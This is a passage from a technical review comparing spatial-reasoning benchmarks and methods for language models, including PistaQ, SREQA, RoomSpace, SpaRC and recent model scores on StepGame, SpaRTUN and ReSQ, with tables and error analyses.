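Larger models trained on much broader text do far better. In Rajpal and colleagues' tests, three recent ones scored between 77% and 83% on ReSQ from the plain text. Such models can also benefit from synthetic spatial training without being fine-tuned on the target benchmark. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-30B on 4,000 synthetic examples, none of them from SpaRTUN, StepGame or SpartQA. One version of the model learned to turn a description into a grid of letters, another learned to describe a given grid, and a third learned both. The model then answered questions from three older benchmarks without drawing anything.

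| Training | StepGame | bAbI task 19 | SpartQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 17.8% | 26.5% |
| Drawing grids | 64.8% | 34.8% | 69.8% |
| Describing grids | 48.8% | 28.5% | 70.7% |
| Both | 63.3% | 38.4% | 75.5% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that learning to draw layouts builds a general understanding of space. The StepGame result partly supports this, because drawing helped and describing didn't. But their drawing instructions use the same grid convention as StepGame, so the training may have taught the model the benchmark's rules as well as how to keep track of a layout.

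On SpartQA, describing grids helped slightly more than drawing them, so the 43-point gain from drawing can't be due to drawing in particular. The original score of 26.5% is also low for a model that gets more than half of StepGame right. As with BERT, part of the improvement may have come from learning to give short, definite answers about positions. Huang and colleagues didn't test the model on ReSQ, where the grid convention would help little and many answers depend on knowing about ceilings, balconies and beds.

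## Separating reading from reasoning: the same pipelines on synthetic and human text

The ReSQ scores so far don't show whether models misread the descriptions or reasoned badly about them. In *Disentangling Extraction and Reasoning in Multi-hop Spatial Reasoning*, Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi (2023) built systems that read and reason in separate stages, and ran them on program-written and human-written text. On program-written text, their pipeline, PistaQ, beat every other system they tried, but it did no better than guessing on descriptions of photographs.

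### PistaQ and SREQA

PistaQ combines trained networks with hand-written rules. In one ReSQ description, a grey car is parked in front of a house with plants on its balcony, and the question is "Are the plants behind the car?"

1. A BERT network marks the phrases that name objects and the phrases that express relations, such as "in front of".
2. A second BERT network looks at each combination of two objects and a relation phrase in a sentence. It decides whether the combination is a real relation and, if so, which type. The result here is front(car, house) and contains(house, plants).
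3. A coreference network gives every phrase for the same object the same number. A simple matching rule then links "the car" in the question to "a grey car" in the story.
4. A solver written in Prolog applies the SpaRTUN rules. If the car is in front of the house, the house is behind the car. The plants are inside the house, so they are behind the car too, and the answer is "yes".

The relation extracted in step 2 leaves out the balcony and places the plants directly in the house, which already assumes that a balcony is part of a house. Some common knowledge can therefore get in during the reading stage. It can also get in when the word "on" is interpreted. In the prompts that Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi wrote for GPT-3.5, pictures on a wall are touching it and in front of it, while a man sitting on a chair is touching it and above it.

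PistaQ's networks learn from sentences in which the objects and relations are already marked. They never train on questions and answers.

SREQA handles the whole task in one network. BERT encodes the question and story together, and extra layers build one vector for each object from all the phrases that refer to it. For each pair of objects, a separate classifier for each relation type estimates whether that relation holds. If two classifiers contradict each other, for instance by predicting both left and right, the network keeps the more probable relation.

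SREQA first learns to predict all the relations in a story, including unstated ones that the Prolog solver has derived. It then trains on the dataset's questions. It learns to imitate the solver during training and does not use it at test time.

### The ranking reverses on photographs

The table gives accuracy in per cent. All the questions are yes/no (YN) questions.

| System | SpaRTUN | SpartQA-Human | ReSQ |
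|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 53.62 | 52.44 | 50.21 |
| BERT | 91.80 | 51.74 | 57.37 |
| BERT, first trained on SpaRTUN | – | 48.95 | 63.60 |
| SREQA | 88.21 | 53.23 | 53.15 |
| SREQA, first trained on SpaRTUN | – | 46.96 | 69.50 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | – | 45.45 | 60.32 |
| GPT-3.5, examples with written reasoning | – | 62.93 | 67.05 |
| PistaQ | 96.37 | 75.52 | 47.21 |

PistaQ scores highest on the first two datasets and lowest on the third. After correction for the majority baseline, its scores are 0.92, 0.49 and −0.06.

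PistaQ's SpaRTUN score is less impressive than it looks, because PistaQ uses the same Prolog solver that generated SpaRTUN's answers. It starts with exactly the rules that produced those answers, while BERT has to infer them from about 20,000 questions.

BERT's lower score isn't simply due to a lack of annotations. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi also trained BERT on extra yes/no questions made from the annotated relations, and it scored 90.71% on SpaRTUN, slightly less than without them. PistaQ scored 96.37% with only a quarter of the annotations. Its advantage must come from the rules, the separate stages or both, but the experiment doesn't show which.

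### How much worse the reading gets

PistaQ's stages can be scored separately. The table shows how its networks scored on stories after training on SpaRTUN. The first three rows are F1 scores averaged over labels, and the last is accuracy. MSpRL, the collection of photo descriptions behind ReSQ, has no coreference annotations.

| Stage | SpaRTUN | SpartQA-Human | MSpRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the phrases | 99.96 | 72.53 | 88.03 |
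| Linking phrases into relations | 99.18 | 60.24 | 71.23 |
| Naming the type of relation | 98.57 | 48.74 | 23.65 |
| Matching phrases for the same object | 99.35 | 81.51 | – |

The solver uses the same rules throughout, so they can't explain why the scores in this table fall. BERT learns the grammar of program-written text almost perfectly. On human text, every stage makes many mistakes, which carry over into the next stage. The score of 23.65 for naming relations in photo descriptions may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the average gives rare relation types the same weight as common ones.

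The earlier example of the two single beds, where the question is whether the beds are below the picture, shows what one of these mistakes can do. A correct run would go like this:

- "The beds" are the same objects as "two single beds".
- The caption gives above(picture, beds).
- Reversing this gives below(beds, picture), so the answer is "yes".

The BERT networks gave "a picture" and "the beds" the same number, 0. They also grouped "a picture" with "the wall" as object 1 and omitted "two single beds". The question became two queries, below(0, 0) and below(0, 1). No extracted fact supported either one, so PistaQ answered "no". Prolog accepts below(0, 0) as a valid query, so nothing in the pipeline flagged the mistake.

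GPT-3.5's extraction also contained an error, though it gave the right answer. It correctly grouped "two single beds" with "the beds" as object 3 and made the picture object 5, but it wrongly grouped "the beds" with "the wall" as object 6. This produced the false fact that the picture is above the wall. The queries were below(3, 5) and below(3, 6). The first was true, and one true query is enough for a "yes". The same extraction would have given a wrong answer if the question had been whether the picture was above the wall.

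### What goes wrong when the relations are given

Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi also ran a diagnostic version of PistaQ that skips extraction and uses the relations annotated in each dataset. The scores are accuracy in per cent, except in the last row, which gives F1.

| Questions | Extracted relations | Annotated relations |
|---|---|---|
| SpaRTUN YN | 96.37 | 99.07 |
| SpaRTUN FR | 94.52 | 99.43 |
| SpartQA-Auto YN | 97.56 | 99.51 |
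| SpartQA-Auto FR | 98.02 | 98.99 |
| SpartQA-Human YN | 75.52 | 79.72 |
| SpartQA-Human FR | 46.80 | 75.16 |

On SpartQA-Human's yes/no questions, the diagnostic version got 114 of 143 right. The extraction networks played no part in the other 29, so something else must explain them. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi traced each error to a cause:

| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Missing or wrong annotations | 20 |
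| Failure to link extracted phrases for the same object | 6 |
| Something the solver's rules don't cover | 3 |

The relations annotated as correct were therefore often wrong. If every annotation had been right and had led to the right answer, the score would have been about 94%. Only three of the 143 questions (2%) exposed a gap in the rules.

This is good evidence that composition wasn't the main obstacle in SpartQA-Human. It also suggests that even people find it hard to turn these stories into formal relations reliably. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi noticed that their coreference network was sometimes right where the annotation was wrong, so the network's measured accuracy of about 82% understates its performance.

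PistaQ's extraction is error-prone, yet it got only six fewer yes/no questions right than the diagnostic version. On the find-relation questions, the gap is 28 points. The difference comes from what PistaQ does when it fails to find a relation.

### When a missing relation counts as "no"

PistaQ answers "no" to a yes/no question if the solver can't derive the relation. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi also changed every official answer of "do not know" to "no". So "no" is marked correct if the story leaves the relation open, or if PistaQ fails to derive a relation that doesn't hold anyway.

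They report how often each system gave each answer, and that 74 of the questions have the answer "yes" and 69 "no". Together with the accuracies, these counts determine almost exactly how many questions of each kind a system got right:

| System | Right on "yes" questions (of 74) | Right on "no" questions (of 69) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68 | 6 |
| BERT, first trained on SpaRTUN | 45 | 25 |
| PistaQ | 41 or 42 | 66 or 67 |

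BERT answered "yes" to nearly every question. PistaQ did worse than BERT on questions whose correct answer was "yes", so its whole lead comes from those whose correct answer was "no". The lead still has some value, because always answering "no" would score only 48%. PistaQ answered "yes" 43 times and was wrong only once or twice. When it finds a chain of relations, its conclusion is nearly always right, but it misses more than 40% of the relations that hold.

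The same weakness is clearer on the find-relation questions, where a missed relation can't produce a correct answer by default. PistaQ's precision on them was 72.11% and its recall only 35.93%. BERT trained on SpaRTUN had a slightly higher F1 score, 50.56 against 46.80.

Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi also attribute PistaQ's better performance on yes/no questions to its solver's ability to handle "all" and "any". In one story, block A contains a blue triangle and block B contains five triangles of other colours. Asked whether B has all of the triangles, GPT-3.5 counted the five in B and answered "yes". PistaQ, with GPT-3.5 as the extractor, checked each triangle in turn and found that the blue one wasn't in B. Checking each object is easy for a program, so the explanation is reasonable. But GPT-4 also got this question right, and the paper has no separate score for questions with quantifiers. The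 default "no" explains more of the counts.

PistaQ's lead over language models on these questions didn't last, since GPT-4 later scored slightly higher without any examples.

### Why the pipeline fails on ReSQ

Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi looked at the first 25 questions in the ReSQ test set to find out why PistaQ did so badly. They judged that 18 needed common knowledge and couldn't be answered from the relations in the text. Of the other seven, only two could be answered from the relations that MSpRL's annotators had marked.

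One description mentions a bar and, separately, an upper level with doors. The question is whether the door is above the bar. A person would answer "yes", because an upper level is above the main one, but no sentence relates the door to the bar. PistaQ has no rule about upper levels, so it couldn't infer the answer even with perfect extraction from the text.

With a sample of only 25, the true share of questions that need common knowledge could be between about 52% and 86%. Several questions come from the same description, which widens that range. The sample agrees with the separate count earlier in this report, in which 64% of the test questions had no clear number of hops.

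If 72% of ReSQ questions need common knowledge, as in the sample, a pipeline with perfect extraction but no common knowledge would score about 64% at best. It would get the other 28% right and answer "no" by default on the 72%, where it would be right about half the time because ReSQ has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. PistaQ's 47.21% is well below 64%, so extraction errors must also have lowered its score a lot.

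With extraction networks trained only on MSpRL, PistaQ did even worse, at 41.96%. Answering "no" to every question would have scored about 50%, and chance can't easily explain a shortfall this large. Part of the reason may be that PistaQ gives no answer when it can't extract a relation from the question itself, which happened with three of the SpartQA-Human questions.

### SREQA's 69.50%

SREQA's best version answered 424 of the 610 ReSQ questions correctly, the highest score in the experiment. That was 36 more than BERT trained on SpaRTUN, a lead of 5.9 percentage points, which is slightly larger than the margin of error of about 5.3 points. It was only 15 more than GPT-3.5 with written reasoning, which is well within the margin of error.

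Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi think that SREQA is less affected by extraction errors because it has no fixed boundary between the stages, and that it learns some common knowledge from ReSQ's training questions. The second point has some support, since SREQA scored 53.32%, close to guessing, when it wasn't trained on those questions.

The data for the first training stage mattered even more than the design. When SREQA learned its relations from MSpRL instead of SpaRTUN, it scored 53.15% on ReSQ. MSpRL's annotators left many relations unmarked and didn't mark which phrases refer to the same object. In the description with the bar, for example, "a bench" and the "it" that a person is lying on count as two different objects. A solver using these annotations misses many true relations, which SREQA then learns to treat as false.

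SREQA is weak evidence for the paper's general conclusion that separating extraction from reasoning improves performance on realistic text. On SpartQA-Human, also written by people, neither version scored clearly above the majority baseline, and on SpaRTUN, SREQA did worse than plain BERT. The conclusion therefore depends on one version's lead on one dataset. That lead barely exceeds the margin and needs to be replicated, since BERT's gain on ReSQ from the same synthetic training almost disappeared in a later rerun. Recent language models have also scored higher than SREQA.

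### Language models as the reading stage

If extraction is the weak point, a better extraction model should help. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi replaced PistaQ's BERT networks with GPT-3.5 and tested the new pipeline on the seven ReSQ questions that didn't need common knowledge. It got all seven right. Guessing would do that about once in 128 tries, so it is unlikely to explain the result, but a true accuracy as low as about 65% could.

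They also tried GPT-3.5 for both stages, adding the extracted relations to the prompt for the model to reason from. This scored 62.62% on ReSQ, compared with 67.05% when the model reasoned from the description alone. They conclude that language models handle ordinary sentences better than structured data. The difference is 27 questions, slightly less than the margin of error, so it may be due to chance. Still, the scores give no evidence that a list of relations helps the model when no solver uses it.

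Long stories cause trouble even for a good reader. Cohn and Blackwell point out that every extra sentence is another chance for a translation error, so accuracy falls with length even if the solver itself is perfect. If a model translates each sentence correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent, it translates all n sentences correctly with probability

pⁿ

In the tests by McPheat and colleagues, GPT-4o with a solver scored about 90% on ten-hop stories, which implies a per-sentence accuracy, p, of about 0.99. Even this excellent accuracy predicts a score of only about 35% on 100-hop stories, and the actual score was about 20%. Such a decline looks just like a failure to reason over many steps, although the solver does all the reasoning.

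In *Dspy-based Neural-Symbolic Pipeline to Enhance Spatial Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Sun and Kuhn let the language model revise its translation by exchanging feedback with a solver over several rounds. The solver uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming, to search for sets of facts that satisfy all the rules. They compare this pipeline on StepGame and SpartQA with two simpler methods, asking the model directly and using a prompt built around facts and rules.

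Solver feedback is most useful for faults that stop a program from running or make its facts contradict each other. A misreading can go unnoticed, as happened with the beds. A rule that nothing can be below itself would have caught that error, but no such rule would catch a model that consistently confused two pieces of furniture.

SpartQA's nested references and quantifiers are also much harder to translate than StepGame's sentences. The language model is more likely to make mistakes before the solver runs, so a solver should help less on SpartQA than on StepGame.

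### Rules have to come from somewhere

A solver can apply only the rules it is given. PistaQ's rules cover relations between whole objects, so they cannot represent the right edge of a block. This gap caused some of its errors on SpartQA, where phrases like "touching the bottom edge" are common. A programmer could add rules for edges, because SpartQA's world is small and has few such concepts. Upper levels and balconies are harder to add, for the same reasons as the ceiling lamp.

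The rules must also match the conventions of the text. Li and colleagues' perfect StepGame score relies on assuming equal steps, which would lead to false conclusions about a real room. Adding a stage between the text and the answer can also introduce errors. When Rajpal and colleagues turned extracted relations into a grid, one of their examples failed because the model misread the rows and columns.

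Language models have roughly the opposite strengths to PistaQ. After tests on ReSQ and two artificial datasets, *Neuro-symbolic Training for Reasoning over Spatial Language* concludes that large models are better at common-sense questions than at long chains of spatial relations. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi suggest combining the two approaches, with a language model supplying common knowledge along with the relations it extracts. For a description of a bedroom, it might add that the lamp is above the bed. The solver would treat this like any stated fact, even if the guess were wrong, as it did when GPT-3.5 put the picture above the wall.

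## RoomSpace and SpaRC: what a scene description leaves open

Misreading caused many of PistaQ's errors on human-written text, so it matters whether generated text is hard to read for the same reasons. In their RoomSpace paper, Li and colleagues argue that the generated text in SpartQA and SpaRTUN is hard for the wrong reasons.

### The objection to unnatural references

Li and colleagues object first to the order of the facts. The program picks facts at random and states them one at a time. In the SpaRTUN story they quote, the fact that an apple is in box one comes before the fact that box one is inside box two. They think a person would start with the two boxes, then list what each contains, and then compare the objects.

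They also object to the names SpaRTUN uses. One fact in that story amounts to "South of A is B", but SpaRTUN calls A "medium orange apple number one" and B "medium orange apple number two". The reader has to guess that the numbers follow the order of mention, and much of the effort goes into working out which apple is which.

Some references can't be worked out. Li found a SpaRTUN story with four midsize green rectangles in which "all midsize green rectangles" refers to only one of them. In another question about the same story, "all things" refers to a single object.

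Mirzaee and colleagues had argued for harder references in 2021, and criticised bAbI's short, templated stories as unrealistic. Their program sometimes identifies an object by its position, as in SpartQA's nested questions, so that a question takes more steps to answer. People do this too, in phrases like "the chair by the window", and a reader who can't follow such phrases will misunderstand many real descriptions. People can also cope with SpartQA-Auto, as the graduate students' high scores showed.

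Both sides can be right, because generated descriptions refer to objects differently from human ones. The volunteers who wrote SpartQA-Human gradually shortened names and relied on context, whereas SpaRTUN repeats the full name and adds a number.

To measure how much each feature matters, researchers could take one set of SpaRTUN scenes and write every story in four versions, with the facts ordered or shuffled and with descriptions or letters as names. This would show how much each feature lowers a model's score, but not whether it is fair to include that difficulty in the test. To judge that, researchers would also need people to describe the same scenes. The objection would be right if scores on the lettered version best predicted scores on the human text. If scores on the original version were the better predictor, its awkward references would be measuring something useful.

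The existing evidence is partial. McPheat and colleagues varied order and names separately, and found that shuffling hurt o4-mini badly on long stories while new names mattered little. This supports the complaint about order. It doesn't bear on references, because each name, whether a symbol, first name, British city or invented word, belonged to only one object.

PistaQ's coreference network gives some support to the complaint about names. Its training on SpaRTUN's generated references carried over imperfectly to SpartQA-Human, where it was much less accurate than on SpaRTUN. However, Rizvi and colleagues checked 80 pieces of reasoning by GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, and none of their examples of common errors involves mistaking one object for another. The examples show misread relations, reversed answers and failures to combine steps.

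### How RoomSpace describes a room

Li and colleagues built RoomSpace with ProcTHOR, a program that generates simulated houses. Each scene is a square kitchen, living room, bathroom or bedroom. The stories mention large objects, such as a desk, and leave out small ones, such as an apple on the desk. Li and colleagues control the difficulty by changing the number of objects, n, and the number of stated relations between pairs of them, m.

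A story can describe the room in several ways:

- **Layout:** where each object is in the room, such as "in the north-east".
- **Contact with walls:** whether an object is against a wall or away from the walls.
- **Directions between objects:** for example, that the fridge is north-east of the table.
- **Distances between objects:** either close or far, or close, medium or far.

The story also has a viewpoint. The top-down version uses north, south, east and west. In the north-facing version, the reader imagines standing at a door in the southern wall and looking in, and the story uses left, right, in front and behind. Li and colleagues point out that these terms would not suit every language. Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, has no words for left and right, and its speakers mainly use cardinal directions.

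RoomSpace removes the two features it criticises, but its language is still templated and every object has a simple name such as "fridge", so it can't show whether a model can interpret the way people refer to objects. When m is n − 1, the smallest value tested, the relations form a chain and the story gives them in order.

### Scoring by consistency

Unlike StepGame, RoomSpace doesn't assume equal steps, so a story can leave several answers open. An answer counts as correct if some arrangement of the objects fits both the answer and the whole story.

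Take a made-up story that uses RoomSpace's definitions:

> The fridge is in the north of the kitchen, against the wall. The plant is in the north-west, against the wall.

RoomSpace's checker treats each object as a point on a 12 × 12 grid and divides the room into nine equal regions. An object against a wall lies in an outermost row or column.

1. The fridge is in one of the four middle columns. The only wall there is the northern one, so the fridge is in the northernmost row.
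2. The plant is in one of the four western columns, so it is further west than the fridge.
3. If the plant is against the northern wall, it is level with the fridge, and the answer is "west".
4. If it is further down the western wall, the answer is "south-west".

Both answers are acceptable, but "north-west" is not, because nothing can be further north than the fridge. A benchmark that took its answer from the simulated room's coordinates would accept only one of the two, and would penalise a model for lacking information that the story leaves out.

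The checker finds such arrangements by backtracking. It places the objects one by one and, when a placement breaks a constraint, goes back and tries another. Stories with distances more often had no solution on a coarser 9 × 9 grid, even though each described a room that existed in the simulation.

To show that a question can have several valid answers, Li and colleagues place A to the left of B and C to the left of A, and conclude that A could be on either side of C. This must be a slip, because the second fact puts A to the right of C. The conclusion would hold if the second fact were only that C is to the left of B.

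### What the RoomSpace scores measure

Li and colleagues tested GPT-3 (Davinci), GPT-3.5 (Turbo) and GPT-4 on yes/no questions about 100 rooms. GPT-4 did best in nearly every setting. Accuracy fell as the number of objects grew from three to seven, and generally rose as a story stated more relations between the same objects. They conclude that models struggle with longer chains of reasoning, and that stating more relations helps by offering shorter routes to the answer.

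Li later tested three small Llama models and reported exact figures. The table shows accuracy in per cent on top-down stories that state only directions between objects. Each row covers 92 to 100 rooms, so a score can be off by about 10 points. The last column isn't from the thesis.

| Objects | Relations | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Estimated score from always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
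| 3 | 2 | 50.0 | – | – | 38 |
| 4 | 3 | 22.0 | – | – | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 12.5 | 32.3 | 21.9 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 21.9 | 45.8 | 26.0 | – |
| 5 | 6 | 19.8 | 36.5 | 34.4 | – |
| 5 | 7 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 46.9 | – |
| 5 | 8 | 53.1 | 41.7 | 51.0 | – |
| 5 | 9 | 63.5 | 56.3 | 60.4 | 62 |
| 6 | 5 | 4.3 | – | – | 0.3 |

A model that loses track in a long chain and guesses should still get about half the yes/no questions right. A score of 4% is far below that, and Turbo scored zero in the same setting.

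The likely reason is the form of the question. RoomSpace asks whether an object *could* be in a certain direction from another, so the answer is "yes" unless the story rules it out. Long chains rule out very little. Suppose that the objects are placed at random and no two are exactly level. On the east–west axis, a chain of n objects fixes the order of the first and last only if every step goes the same way, and the same applies on the north–south axis. The chance of this on either axis is:

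q = 2 / n!

If the question is equally likely to name any of eight directions, seven are impossible when the order is fixed on both axes, five when it is fixed on one, and none when it is fixed on neither. The share of questions with the answer "no" is therefore:

(7/8)q² + (5/8) · 2q(1 − q)

For three objects, q is 1/3 and the share is 38%. For six objects, it is 0.3%. When a story about five objects gives every relation except the one in question, the order of the two objects being asked about is fixed whenever another object lies between them. This raises q to 0.6 and the share to 62%.

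Llama-3-8B's scores follow this pattern closely. Its low scores on long chains and high scores on dense stories are roughly what a model would get by answering "no" whenever a relation doesn't follow from the story. With six objects, a model that always answered "yes" would score close to 100%. These estimates are rough because real furniture isn't placed at random, but they fit the extreme scores much better than a simple loss of reasoning ability does.

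Li's tests on bAbI support this reading. Llama-3-8B got only 40% of the distinct questions in task 17 right, mostly because it replied that the text didn't determine the answer. In one reply it treated "not implied" as "no", answering "NO" and explaining that the statements gave only the vertical relations.

The same habit could explain why the weaker Llama-3.1-8B beat GPT-4 with five objects and four to six relations. GPT-4 must therefore have scored below 33% with four relations. When nearly every correct answer is "yes", a weaker model can score higher by answering "yes" more often. Adding distances to a story slightly raised the scores of Turbo and Llama-3.2-3B, which also fits this explanation because distances rule out more arrangements.

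Models also made real reasoning errors. When Llama-3-8B wrote out its steps, one wrong inference about a sofa and a TV stand invalidated every later step. Separate scores for questions with the answers "yes" and "no" would show how much each problem contributes.

Viewpoint had mixed effects. Turbo did about equally well with top-down and north-facing descriptions when the story and question used the same terms, but its accuracy fell when the story gave the layout in compass directions and the question used left, right, in front and behind. With five objects and four relations, Llama-3.2-3B got 21 of 96 questions right with top-down directions and 13 with north-facing ones. That gap could be due to chance, but north-facing scores were lower in most other settings too.

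Part of the problem may be RoomSpace's use of "in front of". In the published example, for someone looking in from the southern door, a fridge in the north-east is "in front of" a shelving unit in the south-west, even though the fridge is further away. Many English speakers would say that the shelving unit is in front of the fridge, because it is nearer to the viewer. Stories that use the phrase consistently contain clues to its meaning. Turbo's accuracy fell on stories told in compass directions, which contain no such clues.

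Li and colleagues left the find-relation questions, which often have several acceptable answers, for later work. In 2026, Cohn and Blackwell tested a stricter version of this task without stories. They defined a set of relations, gave the model the relations between x and y and between y and z, and asked for every possible relation between x and z. The model got credit only if it named all the possible relations.

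Older models left out most of the possible relations. Across all the sets of relations, including some about time, GPT-4o named only 22% of the relations it should have, while GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort named 98%. GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question about compass directions correctly. Current models can therefore work out which relations two facts allow when the question clearly asks for them.

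### SpaRC's three distinctions

RoomSpace accepts every answer that a story allows. Rizvi and colleagues instead spell out the assumptions that decide what follows from a story. Their framework, SpaRC (Spatial Reasoning Characterization), turns the three assumptions behind StepGame into three distinctions:

- **Points or extended objects:** whether objects have a size.
- **Complete or incomplete relations:** whether "right" also means level. For extended objects, "level" means that their vertical ranges meet or overlap.
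- **Fixed or unspecified distances:** whether a step to the right and a step to the left can cancel out.

These give eight combinations. StepGame and SpaRTUN have opposite settings on all three, and Rizvi and colleagues made two more datasets by changing StepGame's settings. The table applies each to a made-up story in which A is to the right of B, B is to the upper right of C, and C is to the left of D. The question is where A is relative to D.

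| Dataset | Objects | Relations | Distances | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepGame | points | complete | fixed | upper right |
| PS3 | points | complete | unspecified | above |
| PS4 | extended | complete | unspecified | nothing certain |
| SpaRTUN | extended | incomplete | unspecified | nothing certain |

With fixed distances, A is to the right of D, because the two steps to the right outweigh the one to the left. If the distances aren't fixed, D could be further right than A, and the only certainty is that A is above D. In PS4 even that is uncertain, because A could be tall enough to reach down to D's level.

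Some of PS4's official answers may be possible but not certain. In the published procedure, the program tries left, right, above and below in turn and keeps each direction that doesn't contradict the story. A direction can pass that test without following from the story.

### Results and fine-tuning

Rizvi and colleagues also had a program write out the reasoning for each question, one step per sentence, and called the resulting datasets SpaRP (Spatial Reasoning Paths). For their tests they drew 2,000 training and 1,000 test questions from each of the four datasets, with equal numbers at each chain length. All are find-relation questions, and a model had to give exactly the right set of relations. The prompt explained the assumptions in plain language and included five worked examples.

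The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Vote" means that the model answered 20 times and the researchers took the most common answer.

| Model | SpaRTUN | StepGame | PS3 | PS4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 18.9 | 13.7 | 27.3 | 30.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 10.1 | 10.6 | 9.4 | 9.0 |
| Llama-2-70B, vote | 17.1 | 20.3 | 15.2 | 18.3 |
| Llama-2-70B, fine-tuned | 28.0 | 16.6 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
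| GPT-4 | 46.8 | 23.9 | 23.8 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4, vote | 54.3 | 28.6 | 32.5 | 32.9 |

GPT-4's 23.9% on StepGame is much lower than its average with Li and colleagues' step-by-step prompt. That prompt explained how to calculate coordinates, and SpaRP has a larger share of questions that need many hops.

Rizvi and colleagues report that PS3 and PS4 are harder than StepGame. This holds for F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers. GPT-4's F1 fell from 41 on StepGame to 35 on PS3 and 33 on PS4. But when only exact answers counted, GPT-4 with voting scored about four points higher on PS3 and PS4 than on StepGame, and the fine-tuned 13B model scored about twice as high. This may be because dropping uncertain directions leaves shorter answers, which are easier to get exactly right.

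Fine-tuning on the written reasoning raised F1 by about 21 to 32 points for the 13B model and 7 to 13 for the 70B model. Before fine-tuning, the 13B model scored far below chance on StepGame, so it probably wasn't giving usable answers. Some of its gain must come from learning the format, as with BERT on SpartQA-Human. The fine-tuned 13B model also beat the fine-tuned 70B model on PS3 and PS4.

The training and test questions came from the same generators, and Rizvi and colleagues acknowledge that the text lacks the variety of real language, so the gains don't show that a model would read human descriptions any better. *SPARE* (2025) reuses the small SpaRP datasets to train Llama-3-8B with feedback on individual reasoning steps as well as on the final answer.

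### Inside, or inside and touching

The Llama-2 models had particular trouble with topological relations (contact and containment). For chains of equal length, their F1 was lowest on SpaRTUN, the only one of the four datasets that includes such relations. GPT-4 handled these relations much better than even the fine-tuned 70B model.

Some of this trouble comes from SpaRTUN's vocabulary. In one story, a box "has" a white rectangle and "covers" a white diamond. The model concluded that the rectangle was inside the box and touching its edge. This is an error in SpaRTUN, where "has" means inside without touching and "covers" means inside and touching. In ordinary English, "has" doesn't specify whether the rectangle touches the edge. RCC-8 has no single relation that allows both possibilities, so the dataset has to assign one of them to "has".

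Fine-tuning helped the Llama-2 models on SpaRTUN mainly with topological and distance relations, as one would expect if they were learning the dataset's definitions. A model that had learned those definitions could infer too much from "has" in a description of a real room.

Topological questions are harder than compass directions even when the prompt defines every relation, as Cohn and Blackwell's prompts do, so vocabulary doesn't fully explain the difficulty. Average accuracy falls from RCC-5, which ignores whether regions touch, to RCC-8 and then to RCC-22, which has 22 relations. GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and o3 answered every RCC-5 composition question correctly. On RCC-22, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort scored 78% but answered only 67% of the questions correctly in all three runs.

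## Recent language models on StepGame, SpaRTUN and ReSQ

Many of the scores so far come from models from 2024 or earlier, and few experiments ran the same model on both generated and human-written text. In 2026, Rajpal and colleagues ran six models on StepGame, SpaRTUN and ReSQ with the same scripts. They used 500 questions per value of k from the corrected StepGame, 1,121 SpaRTUN questions and all 610 ReSQ test questions. To save money, they gave GPT-5.1 only 125 StepGame questions per value of k and 565 SpaRTUN questions.

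### Scores from plain text

The table gives accuracy in per cent when the models read the original stories. The figures in brackets aren't from the paper. They are corrected for guessing, using a baseline of one in nine for StepGame and the majority baseline for the other benchmarks.

| Model | StepGame | SpaRTUN YN | SpaRTUN FR | SpaRTUN overall | ReSQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 74.3 (0.71) | 75.35 (0.47) | 63.68 (0.58) | 70.00 | 82.60 (0.65) |
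| Qwen3-32B | 67.0 (0.63) | 85.30 (0.68) | 48.80 (0.40) | 68.85 | 80.30 (0.60) |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.8 (0.64) | 82.00 (0.61) | 44.68 (0.36) | 64.90 | 77.21 (0.54) |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.2 (0.54) | 74.20 (0.44) | 43.40 (0.34) | 60.19 | 75.57 (0.51) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.7 (0.38) | 75.45 (0.47) | 32.50 (0.21) | 55.76 | 77.05 (0.54) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 (0.10) | 58.50 (0.11) | 11.80 (−0.03) | 37.25 | 58.60 (0.17) |

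GPT-5.1's raw score is eight points higher on ReSQ than on StepGame, but its corrected score is slightly lower. Llama 3.1 70B's raw and corrected scores are both higher on ReSQ than on StepGame.

None of these models had special training on SpaRTUN, which lowers their scores on it. BERT trained on SpaRTUN scored above 92% there but only 49% on ReSQ, whereas GPT-5.1 scored 70% on SpaRTUN and 83% on ReSQ. A model that relies on ordinary English usage will get some of SpaRTUN's conventions wrong, such as its narrow sense of "has".

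### What the StepGame decline looks like

GPT-5.1's score falls from 99% at k = 1 to 58% at k = 10. k is the maximum number of hops, so the 58% doesn't specifically measure ten-hop reasoning. For instance, one of the paper's "5-hop" examples needs only four relations because one of its five sentences is irrelevant.

The italic rows in the next table show what two imaginary models would score. One is always right on questions of up to three hops and guesses on the rest, and the other is right only on one-hop questions. Both rows assume that every pair of letters in the chain is equally likely to be asked about.

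| | k=1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99 | 92 | 85 | 86 | 79 | 71 | 62 | 61 | 50 | 58 |
| *Right up to three hops* | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 82 | 75 | 68 | 63 | 59 | 55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94 | 78 | 72 | 70 | 65 | 62 | 63 | 61 | 54 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93 | 62 | 50 | 45 | 36 | 37 | 32 | 34 | 30 | 27 |
| *Right on one hop only* | 100 | 70 | 56 | 47 | 41 | 37 | 33 | 31 | 29 | 27 |

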